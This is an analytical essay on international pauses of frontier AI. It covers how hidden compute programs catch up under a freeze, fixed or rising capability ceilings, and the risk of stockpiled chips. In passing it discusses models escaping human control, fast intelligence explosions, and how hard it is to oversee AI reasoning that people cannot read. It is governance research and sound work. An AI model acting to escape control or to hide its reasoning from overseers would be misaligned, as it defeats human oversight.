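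Freezing the frontier makes parity reachable for a hidden program. Without a pause, better methods help both sides equally, and the leader's advantage in effective compute grows from 100-fold to 1,600-fold in two years. Even a developer that could add chips as fast as the leader would keep its one percent share and stay about 15 months behind. With a pause, the program catches up in about four or eleven years, depending on the assumptions. A freeze also makes it easier to lead, because any improvement on the frozen model is then enough.

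A freeze doesn't lower the absolute bar, because a model that can help someone design a pathogen is equally dangerous whether or not other laboratories have a better one. But a freeze does cut off much of the help the program would get in an open race, where the leaders keep discovering methods and selling access to stronger models, and the program can learn from both. In the table, the program takes about twice as long to reach any fixed level if research continues in public, and almost six times as long if governments restrict it. If a freeze didn't slow research at all, the program would reach that level on the same date as without one.

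That is a strong argument that a freeze doesn't help with the absolute bar, but it leaves out who else would have the model. In the open race, the leader reaches ten times the starting model's effective compute in seven or eight months, more than two years before the program does. Under a freeze, the program may be the only one with such a model. If the main danger is that the model escapes human control, the freeze is better, because the model arrives later and fewer developers might build it. If the danger is what a government would do with a model that no rival can match, the freeze delays the danger but makes it worse.

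A pause could also change how hard a government tries. A government has little reason to commit many chips to a program with no chance of success, but it might hide ten times as many once its rivals have stopped. With threefold yearly gains, that would shorten the wait for parity from 4.2 years to 2.1, about as long as the smaller program would have needed to reach the same level without a pause. It is unclear how strongly governments would respond to that incentive.

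The capability level at which the frontier is frozen also matters. Matching the frozen model under Plan A would also clear the absolute bar, but matching the one under MIRI's draft probably would not.

### Whether small developers catch up anyway

The table's "never" assumes that a large ratio of effective compute always means a large difference in capability. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) dispute this in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They expect "meek" models, which are trained on a small, fixed budget, to approach the best models in capability even if nobody pauses.

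Their model starts with two developers who each spend $1,000 on training compute, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. Each year, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing and methods become 2.8 times as efficient. Both developers benefit from this, but one also multiplies its spending by 3.57 a year. The model assumes that loss falls with effective compute C as

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

After t years, the difference in loss between the two developers is therefore

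ΔL = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

This gap grows at first and then shrinks, because each further multiple of compute reduces the leader's loss by a smaller amount. It peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years and falls to 0.09 after ten. On this measure, small developers catch up without any pause, and a freeze would only make this happen sooner.

Although the two developers converge on that measure, the leader's advantage in effective compute grows from 70-fold to about 340,000-fold over the same period. At 15 points per tenfold increase, its lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index would grow from 28 points to 83.

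*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT group, works out when each result applies. If a measure has an upper limit, such as 100 percent on a fixed test, the gap always closes eventually because both developers approach the limit. If it has no limit, the gap generally closes only when the measure grows more slowly than log(log C), which is extremely slow. The length of the tasks a model can complete grows faster than that. An engineer who checks an AI's code every few hours will therefore see less and less difference between a cheap model and the best one, while an engineer who wants the AI to work alone for as long as possible will keep seeing a difference.

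Sometimes the same test supports both conclusions. Scores of 99 and 99.9 percent differ by less than one point, but a model that gets 99 percent of steps right will finish a hundred-step task 37 percent of the time, while one that gets 99.9 percent right will finish it 90 percent of the time. By the scaling law above, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. Similarly, when Gundlach and colleagues modeled tasks that require several correct answers in a row, the big spender's advantage lasted longer.

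The absolute bar resembles a measure with an upper limit. Once a model is capable enough to do a certain kind of harm, extra ability adds little, and small developers will reach that level eventually with or without a pause. Leading is closer to a measure with no limit. Pilz and colleagues point out that in direct competition, such as algorithmic trading, a tiny advantage can bring most of the reward. So if the meek models argument is right, a freeze helps followers less than it seems to on fixed tests, where they would have caught up anyway, but it still helps them a lot where relative position counts. If the leader is frozen, a follower whose methods keep improving eventually catches up on both kinds of measure.

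The argument is also weaker for current models than for those of a few years ago. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds when models learn through reinforcement learning or from data they generate themselves, and both have become central to AI development. The date of the peak is also uncertain, since an older scaling law puts it at about ten years instead of 3.3. Their evidence from real models shows the gap closing quickly between models that are cheap to use and those that are expensive, but the evidence on training is inconclusive.

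### What the complying countries still have

Countries that stop training still have their chips and can use them to run the frozen model, so a program that matches the model is still behind those countries. A country with a hundred times the program's hardware can run a hundred times as many copies. Pilz and colleagues think large developers could use this advantage for defense even when their models are hardly better than an attacker's. For example, many copies can search for software flaws at the same time and repair them.

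A pause may also give defenders more time. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the interval between a leader's discovery of a capability and its spread to smaller groups a "critical period", in which governments can prepare. The program in the table needs two years to reproduce the frozen model's abilities in an open race, and four or eleven years in a pause. There may be no critical period for abilities beyond the frozen frontier, because no law-abiding developer gets there first to warn governments or build defenses with the stronger model.

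Greater numbers help defenders less when attack is easier than defense. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that can't easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker model. Scher and colleagues think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophically dangerous and too hard to defend against. Even where defense eventually wins, as it may in cybersecurity, they expect a period in which AI can attack important systems that nobody has secured yet.

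Buterin's soft pause would give up much of the leader's advantage in the number of copies it can run. If governments switched off 99 percent of the world's AI chips, a hidden program with one percent of the leader's original stock could run as many copies as the leader. The program would also not need permission to keep its chips running.

The complying side can also restart. In Gan's main example, the leader overtakes the follower within two months of resuming, because its hardware has kept growing. Restarting requires working chips and an agreement that lets a country react quickly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that countries give four months' notice before withdrawing, a figure based on the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far. Finke wants the signatories to be able to stay ahead of a hypothetical country outside the agreement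 that has just bought enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and is starting to build a data center.

Four months' notice seems reasonable for an outsider that builds openly. But a covert program may have finished building long before it is discovered. If a country had to give the same notice before responding to a secret violation, it would lose a third of the 12-month response window that Gan's example starts with.

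### Lawful followers catch up too

A freeze lets law-abiding developers gain on the leader too. If the agreement sets a capability ceiling, everyone below it can climb to it. A fixed cap on training compute also lets them catch up, but more slowly. The example frozen model took 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so matching it under MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ requires methods 340 times as efficient. Without research restrictions, that would take 5.3 years if efficiency tripled each year, or 2.5 years if it grew tenfold each year. Gan avoids the problem by assuming that both countries stop all capability research, so the gap between them stays the same as long as they comply.

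If the deal lasts, this mostly matters for commerce and prestige. If it collapses, the leader enters the next race with a smaller advantage, and many more developers can take part. One reader of *AI 2040* argued that after years of published research, dozens of laboratories might be able to build superintelligence, up from one or two; this could happen even if nobody cheats.

Forethought shows how far the balance of hardware shifts in Plan A:

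| Share of the world's AI compute | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| In 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |

The American advantage over China falls from 10:1 to less than 2:1, and publication removes most of the lead in algorithms. Scher and colleagues likewise list the loss of America's technological lead as a drawback of their own agreement. They accept it because they consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous.

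China might see the same shift as its main reason to sign. Letting a follower catch up lawfully could make the agreement less stable, because rivals with similar hardware have less time to respond to each other's cheating. But it could also reduce the follower's temptation to cheat. A follower that expects to do badly in a race gains little from an agreement that preserves the existing balance. In Gan's game, raising the leader's expected share of control in a race from 50 to 55 percent makes the follower more tempted to cheat, and cooperation ends earlier.

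### Thresholds that fall over time

If methods keep improving, a fixed limit on compute permits more capable models every year. Scher and colleagues calculate that with threefold yearly gains, the smallest cluster inspectors need to watch must shrink by a factor of three each year. Starting from 16 H100s, it would shrink to one in two and a half years, or in just over a year with tenfold gains. After five years at the slower rate, the cap on training runs would have to fall from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 4 × 10²¹, which is less than the draft currently lets anyone use without approval.

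Lower caps stop lawful developers from matching or passing the frozen model but don't directly affect a covert program, which ignores them. Lower size limits on unmonitored clusters could help, but only if inspectors can find clusters that small. As Scher and colleagues stress, the danger depends on the absolute number of chips inspectors miss, so the share they find is the wrong measure. Falling thresholds are therefore useful for a few years at most unless something also slows progress in methods. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months.

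### A short, fixed term

Another response is to end the pause before a small program can catch up. At threefold yearly gains, a two-year soft pause cuts the compute needed to match the frozen model to a ninth. A program with a tenth of the original compute would fall just short of parity, and one with a hundredth would need about eleven times the compute it had. At tenfold yearly gains, the requirement falls to a hundredth, so the smaller program would reach parity just as the leaders resumed training and would have almost no time there before they moved ahead.

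A short pause may also provide most of the safety benefit. In Gan's calibration, the probability of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. A joint pause with continued safety research lowers it to 27 percent after one year, 7 percent after two and 2.3 percent after three. These figures assume that the first country to reach TED-AI can also end the danger from its rival, for example through a defensive intervention. If both countries continue to the end regardless, a two-year pause leaves the risk at 79 percent.

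Finke considers a fixed term easy to verify and familiar from other treaties. But AI developers who expect the term to lapse can use the time to prepare, and everyone with a stake in renewal can lobby before the scheduled vote. Finke would combine a fixed initial term with a new organization, founded at the start, that later decides under what conditions development can safely continue.

The main difficulty is that a pause short enough to keep a covert program from catching up may be too short for researchers to make superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues agree that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they prepare for decades because nobody knows how long the safety work will take. The table above suggests that five years would be long enough for a program with one percent of the compute to reach parity if research continued in public, but not if governments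 managed to restrict it.

### A ceiling that rises by agreement

Governments could also keep the target moving. Suppose they raise the permitted level of effective compute by a factor r each year, and the covert program's methods improve by a factor a. A program that starts with a fraction f of the permitted level catches up after

t = ln(1/f)/ln(a/r)

years, and never if r is at least as large as a. With a hundredth of the compute and threefold gains, the program needs 4.2 years when the ceiling is fixed, 6.6 years when it rises by half each year and 11.4 years when it doubles. If the ceiling triples, the program never catches up.

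Raising the ceiling protects parity and the lead by moving the whole world closer to the absolute bar. If the ceiling doubles every year, lawful developers reach ten times the original effective compute in 3.3 years. This is worthwhile only if they can make those models safe in that time. Finke imagines gradual increases that depend on conditions such as progress in safety research or the approval of an expert council. If these conditions aren't met on time, governments would have to choose between raising the ceiling anyway and letting the covert program gain on them.

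If the ceiling rises mainly through larger training runs, as in Plan A, *a* is smaller and even a slow rise is enough to stay ahead of the program. If *a* is 1.5, the ceiling needs to rise by 50% each year. But larger training runs require many more chips, which create a separate danger.

### Stockpiled compute

Tom Davidson objects to Plan A in a post for Forethought, arguing that a government could quickly redirect this hardware if the deal failed. In the scenario, compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Using the AI Futures Project's estimate of a fivefold speedup for each tenfold increase in compute, Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would happen 25 times as fast as in 2030 if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it collapsed in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year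 in 2030 might take two weeks in 2033 and a single day in 2040.

A reader of the Forethought post replied that compute can't remove every delay. If an experiment takes a week, no amount of hardware will produce the result on the first day. That makes a single day hard to believe, but the conclusion holds even under fairly pessimistic assumptions about compute. With a research elasticity of one half, 10,000 times the compute would shorten a year to less than four days, and with one quarter, to about five weeks. Both are much shorter than the months that Gan's agreement relies on.

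Plan A would deter violations with a threat of mutual destruction. Almost all American data centers would be in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and Chinese ones would be in Canada, within American reach. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working. Davidson doubts that either government could detect a violation and destroy the data centers within days, and he is even less sure that it would choose to. To prevent quick rebuilding, the two countries would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

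How serious the objection is depends on what would happen without Plan A. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion is almost certain to kill everyone, making it faster hardly matters. Davidson worries most about the case where a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion and the risk of extinction was around 10 percent. The stockpile could then create a danger that would not otherwise exist.

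The objection applies mainly to governments with large lawful data centers, because the stockpile of chips makes them more dangerous if they cheat. A small hidden program with a fixed stock of chips gets nothing from the stockpile, while complying countries are better protected against it because they can use the stockpile to restart much faster.

Davidson leans toward limiting chips instead and letting capability rise slowly through better software. To keep covert programs from copying that software, he suggests better security, methods that work only at large scale, and software designed to run well only on the lawful projects' hardware. This arrangement has a drawback for safety, because large models that reason in readable text are probably easier to oversee than smaller ones that reason in a form people can't follow.

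His best argument for starting this way is that governments could reverse the decision by adding chips later if slow software progress proves unsafe, though that would take a while. If they build the chips first and then find that they can't police them, they have to destroy enormously valuable data centers and factories. But relying on software could greatly help a hidden program with one percent of the leader's compute. If it meant that usable methods improved threefold a year instead of 1.5-fold, the program would match today's best model in about four years instead of eleven.
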